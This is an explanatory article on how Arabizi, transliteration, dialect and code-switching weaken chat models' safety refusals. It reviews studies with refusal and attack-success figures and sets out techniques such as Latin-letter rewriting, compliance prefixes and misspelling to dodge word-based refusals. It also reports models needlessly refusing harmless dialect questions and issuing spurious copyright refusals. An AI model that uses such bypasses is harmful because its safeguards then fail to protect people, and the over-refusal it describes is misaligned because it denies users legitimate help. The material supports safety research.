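# Arabizi, transliteration, dialect and code-switching as ways past safety refusals in Arabic

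## Written forms of Arabic and how chat models refuse

Arabic news reports, schoolbooks and official letters use Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal variety shared by all Arab countries. In messages to friends, people mostly write the dialect of their own country, and some type it in Latin letters or mix it with English or French. Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime, but this training does not always work across these written forms. A model that refuses a request in MSA will sometimes answer the same request when it is spelled differently.

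How much dialect and Latin-letter spelling weaken refusals varies widely across models and studies. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) gave five small open models the same 210 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), in Egyptian and Levantine dialect, and in Arabizi, the informal Latin-letter spelling. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B refused 88.6% of the prompts in MSA and 30.0% in Arabizi, while the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 3 8B fell only from 94.3% to 83.8%. In *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet gave more unsafe answers to prompts in Latin letters than to prompts in MSA. By contrast, on *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), a benchmark of dialect prompts, seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini, gave unsafe answers to only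 0.20% to 4.60% of 500 harmful prompts. Interpreting these figures requires some knowledge of how Arabic speakers write and how models come to refuse.

### Standard Arabic and the dialects

Arabic is a case of what linguists call diglossia, in which a community uses two varieties of its language for different occasions. Arabic speakers learn a dialect at home and MSA at school, and hardly anyone chats in MSA. The main dialect groups are Gulf (Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the Emirates and their neighbours), Egyptian, Levantine (Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine) and Maghrebi (Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and Libya). Iraqi Arabic has features of its own, and classifications differ on where to put it. Speakers from opposite ends of the region, such as a Moroccan and a Kuwaiti, can struggle to understand each other.

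The dialects differ from MSA in pronunciation, grammar and everyday vocabulary, and they have no official spelling. Some dialect words look like MSA words but mean something else. In *Mizan*, a national benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) give the example of *hwaya*, which means "many" in Iraq but closely resembles the MSA word for "hobby". They tested 27 AI systems, and each scored 14 to 18 points lower on the Iraqi questions than on the MSA ones. A model's command of MSA is therefore a poor guide to its command of a dialect, although part of the gap arises because the Iraqi questions also test local knowledge and document reading.

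### Arabizi, transliteration and code-switching

Arabizi (from *Arabi* and *Englizi*, "Arabic" and "English") became common when early phones did not properly support Arabic script. Writers use the Latin letters closest to each sound, and numerals for sounds that English and French lack. The numeral often resembles the Arabic letter it replaces, as with 3 for ع, a consonant made deep in the throat, and 7 for ح, a strong breathy *h*. *Habibi*, "my love", becomes *7abibi*.

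No authority fixes these spellings. Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, asked 189 Arabic speakers to spell words from their own dialect. People in all five countries they studied closely use 3 and 7 in the same way, but many other spellings differ. In Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia, 9 stands for ق (a *k* made far back in the mouth), while many Egyptians and Lebanese write 2 for the same letter because they pronounce it as a catch in the throat. Moroccans therefore mostly spelled رقيق, "thin" or "delicate", as *r9i9*, while Lebanese mostly spelled it *r2i2*. Writers also drop vowels freely. An earlier collection of Algerian comments, which Keleg and colleagues cite, contained 69 spellings of *in sha'a Allah*, "God willing". Different words can also share a spelling, so *matar* may mean "rain" or "airport".

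Figures on how many people write Arabizi are old and uneven. Tobaili (2016), in *Arabizi Identification in Twitter Data*, put it at 4.9% of tweets from Lebanon and 5.7% of tweets from Egypt. The earlier studies he lists found higher shares in private messages, from 15% in a Saudi sample to 77% in a large set of Egyptian text messages from only 26 people. Use may since have fallen. In the survey by Keleg and colleagues, respondents in the five main countries more often said that their use of Arabizi had decreased since they began texting than that it had increased, and ten Egyptians had stopped using it. Those who still used it most often mentioned faster typing, not having to change keyboards when they switch language, and the informal tone. Others use it with relatives abroad who cannot read Arabic script. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks and had few respondents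 from the Gulf, where Alghamdi and Petraki (2018) had described Arabizi as increasing, especially in Saudi Arabia. How often people type Arabizi to chat models is unknown.

Transliteration also writes Arabic in Latin letters, but it gives each Arabic letter a fixed equivalent, using dots and bars to distinguish similar sounds. Linguists, librarians and textbook writers use it so that a trained reader can recover the original spelling. The word for "morning", صباح, is *ṣabāḥ* in a common scholarly system and *9ba7* in the Arabizi scheme of Al Ghanim and colleagues, where 9 stands for ص, a heavy *s*, rather than ق. A native speaker texting a friend would almost never type the scholarly version.

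Code-switching is a change of language and can happen in any script. In *Linguistic code-switching new norm for young Saudis* (Arab News, 2025), a Saudi student says he will begin a sentence in Arabic, reach a complex business concept "and flip to English mid-stream". Code-switching and Arabizi often occur together, and one Lebanese tweet that Tobaili quotes mixes French, Arabizi and English in a single line. Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre (2026) distinguish the two in *Scripts Through Time*, a survey of transliteration in language technology. If an experiment changes script and language at once, researchers cannot tell which change affected the result.

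### One request in six forms

The differences are easiest to see in a harmless sentence, "I want the lentil soup recipe now".

| Form | Sentence | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | أريد وصفة حساء العدس الآن | Starting point |
| Egyptian | عايز وصفة شوربة العدس دلوقتي | Vocabulary: the words for "want", "soup" and "now" |
| Gulf | أبي وصفة شوربة العدس الحين | Vocabulary: the same three words, with other choices for "want" and "now" |
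| Arabizi, from Egyptian | 3ayez wasfet shorbet el 3ads delwa2ty | Script and spelling; the words stay Egyptian |
| Transliteration, from MSA | urīdu waṣfat ḥasāʾ al-ʿadas al-ān | Script; the words stay MSA |
| Arabic and English mixed | عايز recipe لشوربة العدس دلوقتي | One noun becomes English, and a preposition follows it |

The Egyptian and Gulf versions keep the MSA words for "recipe" and "lentil" unchanged, so anything that works by recognising those two words will still work. The Arabizi version means the same as the Egyptian one but shares no letters with it. It is also one of many possible spellings: another Egyptian might leave out half the vowels, and a Gulf writer would end the sentence with *al7een*. The mixed version changes little of the text, but the change may affect the model a lot if the English word is the most important one in the request.

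### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. At that stage, the model continues a harmful request much as it continues any other. In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example requests paired with the answers they want, including refusals for harmful requests and helpful replies for the rest. Many developers also add preference training, which pairs each request with a better and a worse answer and makes the model more likely to give the better one.

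Zbib and colleagues show how much the results of refusal training depend on the mix of examples. When they trained their five models on refusals alone, the models soon refused nearly everything. After ten training steps, Llama 3 refused 100% of harmless questions, and ALLaM, an Arabic model from Saudi Arabia, refused 99.9%. Mixing in a large majority of helpful answers restored some of the models' ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The best versions refused about 90% to 93% of harmful prompts on a large test set, mostly in MSA, and wrongly refused 14% to 23% of harmless ones. Such training teaches a model to separate two sets of examples, so what it refuses depends on which examples are in each set.

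The researchers translated all the harmful examples in this extra training from an English collection into MSA. The models saw no refusals in Arabizi during it, so the last column below shows whether its effect carried over to Arabizi. The other columns give refusal rates before it, when the models had only their makers' safety training.

| Harmful prompts refused | MSA | Egyptian | Levantine | Arabizi | Arabizi after extra training |
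|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 94.8% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 70.0% | 74.8% |
| Fanar 9B (Qatar) | 93.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 43.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 83.8% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.2% | 71.4% | 78.1% | 22.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 73.8% | 77.1% | 30.0% | 43.3% |

Some of what the models learn from MSA carries over to Arabizi, since every model improves, but none reaches 90% and three stay below 55%. Scores fall far less in the dialects, which keep the Arabic script, than in Arabizi, and ALLaM's dialect scores do not fall at all. A language model converted the prompts to Arabizi, and two annotators judged 22 of a sample of 30 natural or mostly natural, so scores on real users' Arabizi might differ somewhat.

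A refusal learned in MSA may not carry over to Arabizi, because a model processes text as short fragments and an Arabizi sentence shares almost none of them with the same sentence in Arabic script. Training on MSA ties refusal to patterns in MSA text. The model will refuse the same request in Arabizi only if it already connects the two spellings well enough to recognise the request as the kind it learned to refuse. Safety examples in dialect or Arabizi are scarce, so models get little direct training in making this connection. Jayakumar and colleagues note that models often treat different scripts as distinct distributions, which can let a prompt get past safeguards trained on formal scripts. Zbib and colleagues consider their MSA-only training a plausible cause of the weak transfer, but they ran no comparison with examples originally written in Arabizi and leave the cause as a hypothesis.

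A poor connection can also make a model refuse too often. In the same experiment, Llama 3 refused 16.0% of harmless prompts in MSA and 49.6% in Arabizi, while ALLaM refused 10.8% and 45.0%. Both models therefore do well on harmful Arabizi partly because they refuse many Arabizi prompts, harmful or not. Alseelawi and Aljumaily found the same fault in a frontier model. The version with the strictest safeguards in the newest model family they tested refused to explain everyday Iraqi words, treating the questions as policy violations, but answered every MSA question.

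Changing the language of a prompt can also make refusals more or less frequent. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in 26 models, compared English prompts with Arabic, Persian and Turkish ones. Models refused less often in the local language when told to answer as a person from the culture, and more often when told to answer as an outside observer. Safety data that is mostly in English would explain this pattern, because a model with little safety training in a language misjudges risk in both directions. Less formal kinds of Arabic may therefore increase refusals as well as reduce them.

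### Guard models and attack success rate

Many services supplement the chat model's own training with a guard model, a second model that only labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, and block whatever it labels unsafe. A guard can catch a harmful answer that the chat model failed to refuse. But the guard is also trained on examples from particular languages and scripts. Meta does not list Arabic among the supported languages of Llama Guard 3, one of the guards that Zbib and colleagues tried.

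Researchers also use guard models to score experiments, since reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, and the same limitation applies. In an audit, Qwen3Guard, which identified the refusals in the table above, matched human judgement on about 90% of MSA answers and 77.5% of Arabizi answers. The human annotators agreed with each other on only 75% of the Arabizi answers.

The usual summary of such an experiment is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get past the model's safety behaviour:

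attack success rate = (prompts counted as successes ÷ all harmful prompts) × 100%

The measured success rate depends on what counts as a success. Al Ghanim and colleagues counted only clearly unsafe answers, as a share of all 520 prompts. A looser count would include every answer that is not a refusal. That can mislead badly with unusual spellings, because a model that cannot read a request may translate it or reply about something else instead of refusing. Annotators in the study by Zbib and colleagues examined 44 answers that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt. They judged that 25 were harmful or enabling, nine mixed a refusal with some leakage, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user somewhere safe.

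Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate of 30.0% in Arabizi does not mean an attack success rate of 70%. *ArabicDialectSafety* counts unsafe answers, and it uses dialect prompts and a different set of models, so its low figures do not contradict the steep drop in Arabizi refusals. Those figures are also uncertain, because the model that judged the answers agreed with a human annotator on 77.7% of the 242 that the annotator relabelled.

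## Arabizi and transliteration: the 2024 experiment on GPT-4 and Claude 3

Al Ghanim and colleagues at the University of Central Florida ran the fullest test of Latin-letter Arabic on commercial chat models, and presented it in November 2024 at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology. They tested GPT-4-0613, which OpenAI released in June 2023, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2024. Both companies have since retired these models.

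### Preparing the prompts

The researchers started from AdvBench, a public English list of 520 harmful requests that covers cybercrime, misinformation, discrimination, threats and dangerous or illegal advice. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, translated the list into MSA, and the researchers proofread the result. They then replaced the Arabic letters one by one with Latin equivalents, in three ways: Arabizi with numerals, Arabizi with the nearest English letters in place of numerals, and transliteration with accents and dots. Applied to a harmless phrase, "the lentil recipe", their scheme gives roughly this:

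| Form | "The lentil recipe" |
|---|---|
| MSA | وصفة العدس |
| Arabizi with numerals, in the experiment | w9fh al3ds |
| Arabizi without numerals, in the experiment | wsfh alads |
| Transliteration, in the experiment | wṣfẗ al-ʿds |
| Arabizi as an Egyptian might type it | wasfet el 3ads |

Arabic script normally leaves out short vowels, so letter-by-letter mapping leaves them out of the Latin text too, whereas people who text in Arabizi usually write at least some of them. The mapped prompts also keep the vocabulary and grammar of MSA. Real Arabizi is mostly dialect, or at least most of the Arabizi that language researchers have collected is, as Keleg and colleagues point out. Some of the numerals are also unusual, such as 8 for ق, where most people would type 9 or 2. The transliteration is no more natural, since it gives *ṣbāḥ* for "morning" where a linguist would write *ṣabāḥ*.

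All four Arabic versions of a prompt contain the same words in the same order, so any difference in the answers must come from the spelling. But a model that learned Arabizi from real messages may interpret the experiment's Arabizi prompts less accurately than a real user's. The experiment cannot show whether more natural spelling would have led to more refusals, more harmful answers or both.

### Sorting the answers

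The researchers sent the prompts to both models automatically, using settings that made the answers as repeatable as possible. They read the answers themselves because they expected automatic scoring to fail on such unusual text. For example, one model answered a request about a weapon with instructions about an Egyptian desert of the same name. A program that only looked for refusals would have counted that as a successful attack.

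Two annotators went through the output and agreed on five categories:

- Direct refusal: the model says it cannot help.
- Advice: the model warns that the request is illegal or harmful, or offers something opposite. GPT-4 met one request for an article promoting violence against a group with an article about peace.
- Translation: the model translates the prompt into English or converts it to Arabic script, and stops there.
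- Misunderstanding: the model misses the point or gives an unrelated answer.
- Unsafe: the model gives a clearly harmful answer.

The first two count as refusals and the other three as non-refusals. The researchers began with only direct refusals, then added a category for advice when they saw answers that declined without saying so. They separated translation from misunderstanding for a similar reason.

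### What the models did

The table gives the share of the 520 prompts in each category. Leetspeak is English with some letters replaced by digits, and the researchers included it as the nearest English counterpart to Arabizi. The "agreement phrase" is a compliance prefix, a few words added after the request to make it look as if the model has already begun to help.

| Model and form | Direct refusal | Advice | Translation | Misunderstanding | Harmful |
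|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English | 99.04% | 0% | 0% | 0.58% | 0.38% |
| GPT-4, leetspeak | 63.27% | 5.19% | 27.12% | 0.96% | 3.46% |
| GPT-4, MSA | 92.12% | 3.08% | 0% | 2.31% | 2.50% |
| GPT-4, MSA with agreement phrase | 87.88% | 1.54% | 0% | 4.23% | 6.35% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi with numerals | 11.73% | 5.38% | 18.46% | 60.96% | 3.46% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi without numerals | 13.08% | 19.23% | 11.15% | 46.35% | 10.19% |
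| GPT-4, transliteration | 13.27% | 22.50% | 23.46% | 28.65% | 12.12% |
| Claude 3, English | 99.42% | 0.19% | 0% | 0.38% | 0% |
| Claude 3, leetspeak | 99.42% | 0.19% | 0% | 0.38% | 0.19% |
| Claude 3, MSA | 98.46% | 0.77% | 0% | 0.58% | 0.19% |
| Claude 3, MSA with agreement phrase | 98.65% | 0.19% | 0% | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| Claude 3, Arabizi with numerals | 34.81% | 10.00% | 1.35% | 52.12% | 1.92% |
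| Claude 3, Arabizi without numerals | 45.58% | 15.19% | 1.73% | 32.88% | 4.62% |
| Claude 3, transliteration | 80.19% | 10.00% | 0% | 7.12% | 2.88% |

GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 13 prompts in MSA, 18 in Arabizi with numerals, 53 in Arabizi without numerals and 63 in transliteration. The corresponding counts for Claude 3 were 1, 10, 24 and 15. GPT-4's increase from 13 to 18 is small enough to be chance. The other increases over MSA are too large to be chance, although Claude 3's start from a single harmful answer and its rate of harmful answers stays below 5%.

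Arabizi with numerals, the form closest to everyday texting, produced the fewest harmful answers of the three on both models. GPT-4 gave the most harmful answers to transliteration, which hardly anyone uses in chat. Al Ghanim and colleagues acknowledge that the models understood transliteration better, but that people in Arabic-speaking countries are more likely to type Arabizi.

Readability explains much of the difference between the two kinds of Arabizi. The researchers noticed that both models understood the prompts better without numerals, and misunderstandings fell from 61% to 46% on GPT-4 and from 52% to 33% on Claude 3. Some of the newly understood prompts led to refusals and others to harmful answers, so both rates rose. On GPT-4, refusals of either kind rose from 17.1% to 32.3%, and harmful answers from 3.46% to 10.19%.

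The comparison with leetspeak suggests that part of the effect has little to do with Arabic. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3.46% of leetspeak prompts, the same rate as for Arabizi with numerals, although it misunderstood very few of the leetspeak prompts. Claude 3 handled leetspeak almost perfectly but still gave harmful answers to some Arabizi prompts, so its weakness was more specific to Arabizi.

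A smaller test points instead to the model's knowledge of the language. The researchers also gave the MSA prompts, in ordinary Arabic script, to Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta intended for English. It misunderstood 52.88% of them and gave harmful answers to 6.73%, compared with 0.38% in English. A model that knows a language badly can therefore show the same mixture of misunderstandings and occasional harmful answers without any change of spelling.

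### How many non-refusals were harmful

GPT-4's results for Arabizi with numerals show how misleading a refusal rate can be. Direct refusals (11.73%) and advice (5.38%) together made up 17.11% of the answers, so GPT-4 did not refuse 82.9% of the harmful requests. But of the 431 answers that were not refusals, 317 were misunderstandings, 96 were translations and only 18, or about one in 24, were harmful.

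For someone worried about misuse, 18 answers out of 520 is the relevant figure. It can still make the model's safety training look better than it was, because a model that misreads a request has no real opportunity to refuse it. A second calculation leaves those cases out and asks how often the model gave a harmful answer when it engaged with the request, either by refusing or by helping:

harmful share = harmful answers ÷ (direct refusals + advice + harmful answers)

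For GPT-4, this is 2.6% in MSA, from 2.50 ÷ (92.12 + 3.08 + 2.50), and 25.3% in transliteration, from 12.12 ÷ (13.27 + 22.50 + 12.12).

| Model and form | Not refused | Harmful, of all prompts | Harmful, of answers that engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MSA | 5% | 2.50% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi with numerals | 83% | 3.46% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi without numerals | 68% | 10.19% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4, transliteration | 64% | 12.12% | 25.3% |
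| Claude 3, MSA | 1% | 0.19% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3, Arabizi with numerals | 55% | 1.92% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3, Arabizi without numerals | 39% | 4.62% | 7.1% |
| Claude 3, transliteration | 10% | 2.88% | 3.1% |

On this measure, Arabizi with numerals looks much worse for GPT-4 than the raw rate suggests. Harmful answers rise from 2.50% to 3.46% of all prompts, but from 2.6% to 16.8% of the answers that engaged with the prompt. GPT-4's confusion was hiding a weakness in its refusals, and a model that read Arabizi better but had the same safety training would probably have given more harmful answers.

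The calculation itself has two weaknesses. First, a model that translates a prompt has presumably understood some of it, and counting translations as engagement lowers the figure for transliteration from 25.3% to 17.0%. Second, GPT-4 engaged with 508 prompts in MSA but only 249 in transliteration, and those 249 may not be typical. They could be the requests with the simplest words, or the ones where GPT-4 did not recognize the most alarming word in its new spelling. The tenfold difference suggests that refusals weakened, but it is a much less reliable measure of how much.

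"Harmful" also covers a wide range of answers here. Among the researchers' examples of what Arabizi prompts could draw out, one GPT-4 answer lists broad kinds of abuse, such as violence and neglect, then urges the reader to recognise and report them. A Claude 3 answer gives practical advice on avoiding detection after a crime, and is the only one of the two that would be of much use to anyone planning harm.

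### Did Standard Arabic hold?

Al Ghanim and colleagues conclude that "using Arabic in its original form to prompt LLMs is safe", and that even adding the agreement phrase did not produce unsafe content. This is nearly right for Claude 3, which gave one harmful answer in MSA and three once they added the phrase.

The table of results contradicts this claim for GPT-4. Adding the phrase raised the number of harmful answers in MSA from 13 to 33 out of 520, or 6.35%, nearly twice the rate for Arabizi with numerals. That is still below the rates for the other two Latin-letter forms, but the researchers did not test those with the phrase, so its effect on them is unknown. In separate tests in the models' chat windows, GPT-4 and Claude 3 still refused prompts they had refused in MSA when the phrase was added. Those tests covered only a few hand-picked cases, so they are weaker evidence than the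 full run.

Later work gives even less reason to call MSA safe. In *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026), specialists attacked seven models entirely in MSA, with 801 prompts that used tactics such as role play, hypothetical scenarios and gradual escalation. Human raters judged 46% of GPT-4o's answers and 32% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to be at least slightly unsafe. These rates are not comparable with those from AdvBench, because the specialists recorded the most effective prompt they could find for each scenario, and a quarter of the prompts concern Islamic and Arab cultural norms, where "unsafe" can mean something quite different from help with a crime. But they do show that a person willing to keep rewording prompts could get past both companies' newer models using only MSA.

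In the 2024 experiment, both models gave fewer harmful answers when the same plain request was written in MSA than when it was written in Latin letters, but the results don't guarantee that either model will refuse a harmful request in MSA.

### Answers tied to particular words

While reading the output, Al Ghanim and colleagues found two kinds of answer that made no sense as responses to the request.

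Claude 3 often responded to transliterated prompts by saying that it could not reproduce copyrighted material, although nobody had asked it to. The researchers attribute about 14% of its refusals in transliteration to this. Harmless requests were also affected. For example, Claude 3 wrote a blog post encouraging friendship and love when asked in Arabic script, but when asked in transliteration it declined to reproduce copyrighted text and offered to summarise an article that did not exist. It tended to respond this way when a prompt combined certain verbs for writing or creating with certain nouns for kinds of work.

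This makes Claude 3's high refusal rate in transliteration, 90.2% with advice included, less impressive. Some of those refusals did not depend on the request being harmful. Others mentioned copyright and then advised against the harmful part, so the model had evidently interpreted it correctly.

GPT-4 refused 24 of the MSA prompts while describing itself as an assistant made by Google, most visibly when the prompts mentioned false information. These prompts were in ordinary Arabic script, so Latin letters cannot have caused this behavior.

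The researchers suggest that both models had learned shortcuts. In shortcut learning, a model connects a surface feature of the text, such as a particular word, with a particular output and relies less on the meaning of the whole request. If a refusal depends on a particular word, changing that word's spelling might remove the refusal. The researchers also suspect that a filter checks Claude 3's incoming text for copyright problems, though they could not see inside either company's system.

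The researchers tested the idea by altering prompts. For GPT-4, they had another model misspell words in the MSA prompts while keeping them recognisable to an Arabic speaker. For Claude 3, they mixed some Arabic letters into the transliteration and added extra words at both ends.

| Prompts altered | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, linked to copyright answers (60 prompts) | 1.67% | 14.17% |
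| Claude 3, other refused prompts (395) | 0% | 5.06% |
| GPT-4, linked to Google answers (24 prompts) | 0% | 18.75% |
| GPT-4, other refused prompts (438) | 0% | 0.88% |

In both models, the alterations had a larger effect on the prompts that had produced odd answers, as the shortcut hypothesis predicts, but the evidence is thin. The GPT-4 result rests on 24 prompts, and 18.75% of 24 is not a whole number, so the figure probably represents 9 harmful answers in two attempts at each prompt. The groups also differ in subject. The Google answers clustered around misinformation, and GPT-4 may have refused such requests less firmly than requests about weapons or violence, regardless of wording. For Claude 3, the researchers added words and changed the spelling at the same time, so the added words may have mattered more. Misspelling can also change a prompt's meaning. When GPT-4 converted transliterated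 prompts, it sometimes turned "fake news" into "job news", and answering a request about job news is not a safety failure.

The misspelling test matters for the claim about MSA because the prompts stayed in Arabic script, yet GPT-4 gave harmful answers to some that it had refused when they were spelled correctly. Researchers have since studied the internals of open models to find out why unusual spelling affects refusals (see the next section). Al Ghanim and colleagues also tested a defence, an instruction to convert each prompt before answering, and its results are covered with the other defences.

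### Later tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment on the commercial models of 2025 or 2026. Three studies from 2026 test Latin-letter Arabic on open-weight models, but they differ in how they made the prompts and what they measured.

| Study | Models | Refused in Arabic script | Refused in Latin letters | Harmful in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
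| Al Ghanim and colleagues, Arabizi with numerals | GPT-4 | 95.2% | 17.1% | 3.46% |
| Al Ghanim and colleagues, Arabizi with numerals | Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.2% | 44.8% | 1.92% |
| Zbib and colleagues | Five open models, 3B to 9B | 86.2% to 94.8% | 22.9% to 83.8% | Not reported |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Aya Expanse 8B | Not given here | About 16% | Not reported |
| Bin Safi | Ten open models, 1B to 27B | 93.2% on average | 25.4% on average | 0.75% on average, 4.0% at most |

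The highest reported success rate comes from *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a benchmark of 18 languages. They translated 385 AdvBench prompts with Google Translate, converted the Arabic ones to Latin letters and reported an attack success rate of 84% on Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. But they counted an attack as successful whenever a guard model did not label the answer a refusal. They removed garbled answers and answers in the wrong language, but a fluent reply about something else would pass both checks, so the 84% shows that Aya rarely refused but does not show how often it helped. Counted the same way, GPT-4's 2024 result for Arabizi with numerals would have been 82.9% instead of 3.46%.

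Zbib and colleagues, whose refusal rates appear in the previous section, never equate a non-refusal with harm. Their audit of answers included only ten non-refusals to harmful Arabizi prompts, too few to show what a typical one contained.

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. Bin Safi took 200 AdvBench requests in machine-translated Arabic, had them converted to Arabizi by hand, and had a native speaker check that they read naturally. She gave both versions to ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Like Al Ghanim and colleagues, she separated on-topic answers from off-topic ones.

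| Average over ten models | Arabic script | Arabizi |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 93.2% | 25.4% |
| Answered on topic | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Wandered off topic | 1.2% | 64.2% |
| Unusable text | 0.1% | 5.5% |

Refusals fell sharply, but almost all the answers that replaced them were off topic. The share of answers that addressed the request without refusing fell slightly, from 5.6% to 5.0%. A second model checked the on-topic answers for specific, usable harmful content. It found 15 cases among the 2,000 Arabizi answers, and none for five of the ten models. Bin Safi ran the same test on Hindi in Latin letters and on English leetspeak. Across all three tests, the rewritten requests produced 50 answers with such content, compared with 66 for the originals, so rewriting did not increase harm overall.

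Some of the contrast with 2024 comes from the method. Bin Safi cut answers off after 96 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, which may be too early for the dangerous detail to appear. When she repeated part of the test on five of the models at 256 tokens, the rate of specific harm stayed at or below 4.0% in every combination of model and script. Her standard for harm is also stricter. It excludes general or fictional material, so the GPT-4 answer that listed kinds of abuse would probably not have counted.

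Her largest model, Gemma 3 27B, behaves more like GPT-4 than the others do. It refused 74% of the Arabizi requests, answered 14% on topic and gave specific harmful content for 4%. Of the responses that either refused or stayed on topic, 4.5% were harmful by her strict standard. Counting every on-topic answer as harmful would raise that to 16%, close to GPT-4's 16.8% on Arabizi with numerals. The small models gave little harmful help largely because they lost track of the request, and this protection shrinks as models get better at reading Arabizi.

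How far refusals fall in Arabizi also varies by study. Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate fell from 97% to 12% in Bin Safi's test, but the model still refused 30.0% of the Arabizi prompts in Zbib and colleagues' test. The gap is wider for Llama. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 91% to about 12% in the first study, while the slightly older Llama 3 8B kept most of its refusals in the second. The studies used different requests, ways of writing Arabizi and models to label the answers, and any of these could explain the gap. Bin Safi also cites *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models* (Jamil and Rafi, 2026) for a similar effect in Urdu typed in Latin letters.

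For newer commercial models, the closest evidence is *ArabicDialectSafety*, which found low rates of unsafe answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and others. However, its prompts test dialect, and a model can handle Egyptian in Arabic script much better than the same sentence in Latin letters. Bin Safi did not test any frontier models and expects that they could differ in either direction from the models she tested. A model that reads Arabizi fluently may recognise a harmful request and refuse it, or it may understand the request well enough to answer it.

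## Why a change of script can prevent a refusal

To refuse a harmful request in romanised Arabic, a chat model has to do four things:

1. split the text into tokens, the short fragments it works with
2. recover the meaning of the request
3. recognise that the request is harmful
4. turn that recognition into a refusal

A model has no separate part for each step, but experiments can test them more or less separately.

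Developers choose a model's tokens before training, mostly by picking common fragments from a large collection of text. A frequent word in Arabic script may get a token of its own. Arabizi words rarely do, so *3ayez*, "I want", might become *3*, *ay* and *ez*, and another spelling, *3ayz*, might split differently. These fragments also appear in prices, English words and Spanish surnames, so each one is a poor clue to the meaning. Whether the model can work out the meaning from the combination depends largely on how much Arabizi its training data contained.

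If a model cannot work out what a request means, its answer will usually be based on a misunderstanding. To give a harmful answer, it must understand the request and then either miss the harm or recognise it and still not refuse.

### How the risk changes with comprehension

The share of harmful answers depends on how many requests the model understands and how many of those it refuses:

harmful answers = share understood × (1 − share of those refused)

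Some invented numbers show how this can behave as a model gets better at reading Arabizi:

| Model's reading of Arabizi | Understood | Refused, of those understood | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Partial | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Good | 95% | 98% | 2% |

A model that can only partly interpret Arabizi is the most vulnerable, because it can give useful answers but its safety training has not fully carried over. The same can happen within a single prompt, if the model interprets enough of the text to write a useful answer but detects only a weak sign that the request is harmful.

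Harmful answers peak at middling comprehension only if refusals improve along with comprehension. If the model with good comprehension still refused only 20% of what it understood, 76% of its answers would be harmful.

Bin Safi's results give this account some support. The table shows how often her ten models engaged with a harmful prompt, either by refusing it or by answering on topic, and how often they gave specific harmful content. It covers Arabizi and Hindi in ITRANS, a fixed scheme for writing it in Latin characters.

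| Model | Arabizi, engaged | Arabizi, harmful | Hindi, engaged | Hindi, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% | 0% | 26% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18% | 1.5% | 31% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% | 34% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 1.0% | 36% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29% | 0.5% | 37% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 56% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
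| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 0.5% | 65% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 4.0% | 94% | 2.0% |

In Hindi, the models with the highest rates of harm engaged with about a third of the prompts, and models that engaged with far fewer or far more had lower rates. In Arabizi, Gemma 3 27B had the highest rate of harm and also understood the script best. It understood most of the requests but refused far fewer than the 97% it refused in Arabic script, so its comprehension carried over to Arabizi better than its refusals did.

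The evidence is weak, because one percentage point is only two answers and the models differ in much more than reading ability. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of comprehension. Gemma 3 1B refused more than half of the prompts in both languages but could turn only 22.5% of the Hindi ones back into roughly correct Hindi script, so it may refuse after recognising very little.

Research on other languages also finds that a model can appear safe because it understands a prompt poorly. In *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark of African languages, switching from English mainly led to more answers that were neither harmful nor refusals. Among languages written in Latin script, those with more training data had fewer of these answers and fewer harmful ones, which fits the expectation that risk falls at higher levels of comprehension.

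Romanisation can also lower the measured success rate of attacks. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) reported in *IndicJR* that it fell from 75.5% in the original scripts of South Asian languages to 41.6% in Latin letters. But they mostly used harmless tasks wrapped in manipulative instructions, and models had to declare in a fixed format whether they were complying. A malformed reply counted as an abstention, so a model could score as safer because the spelling confused it.

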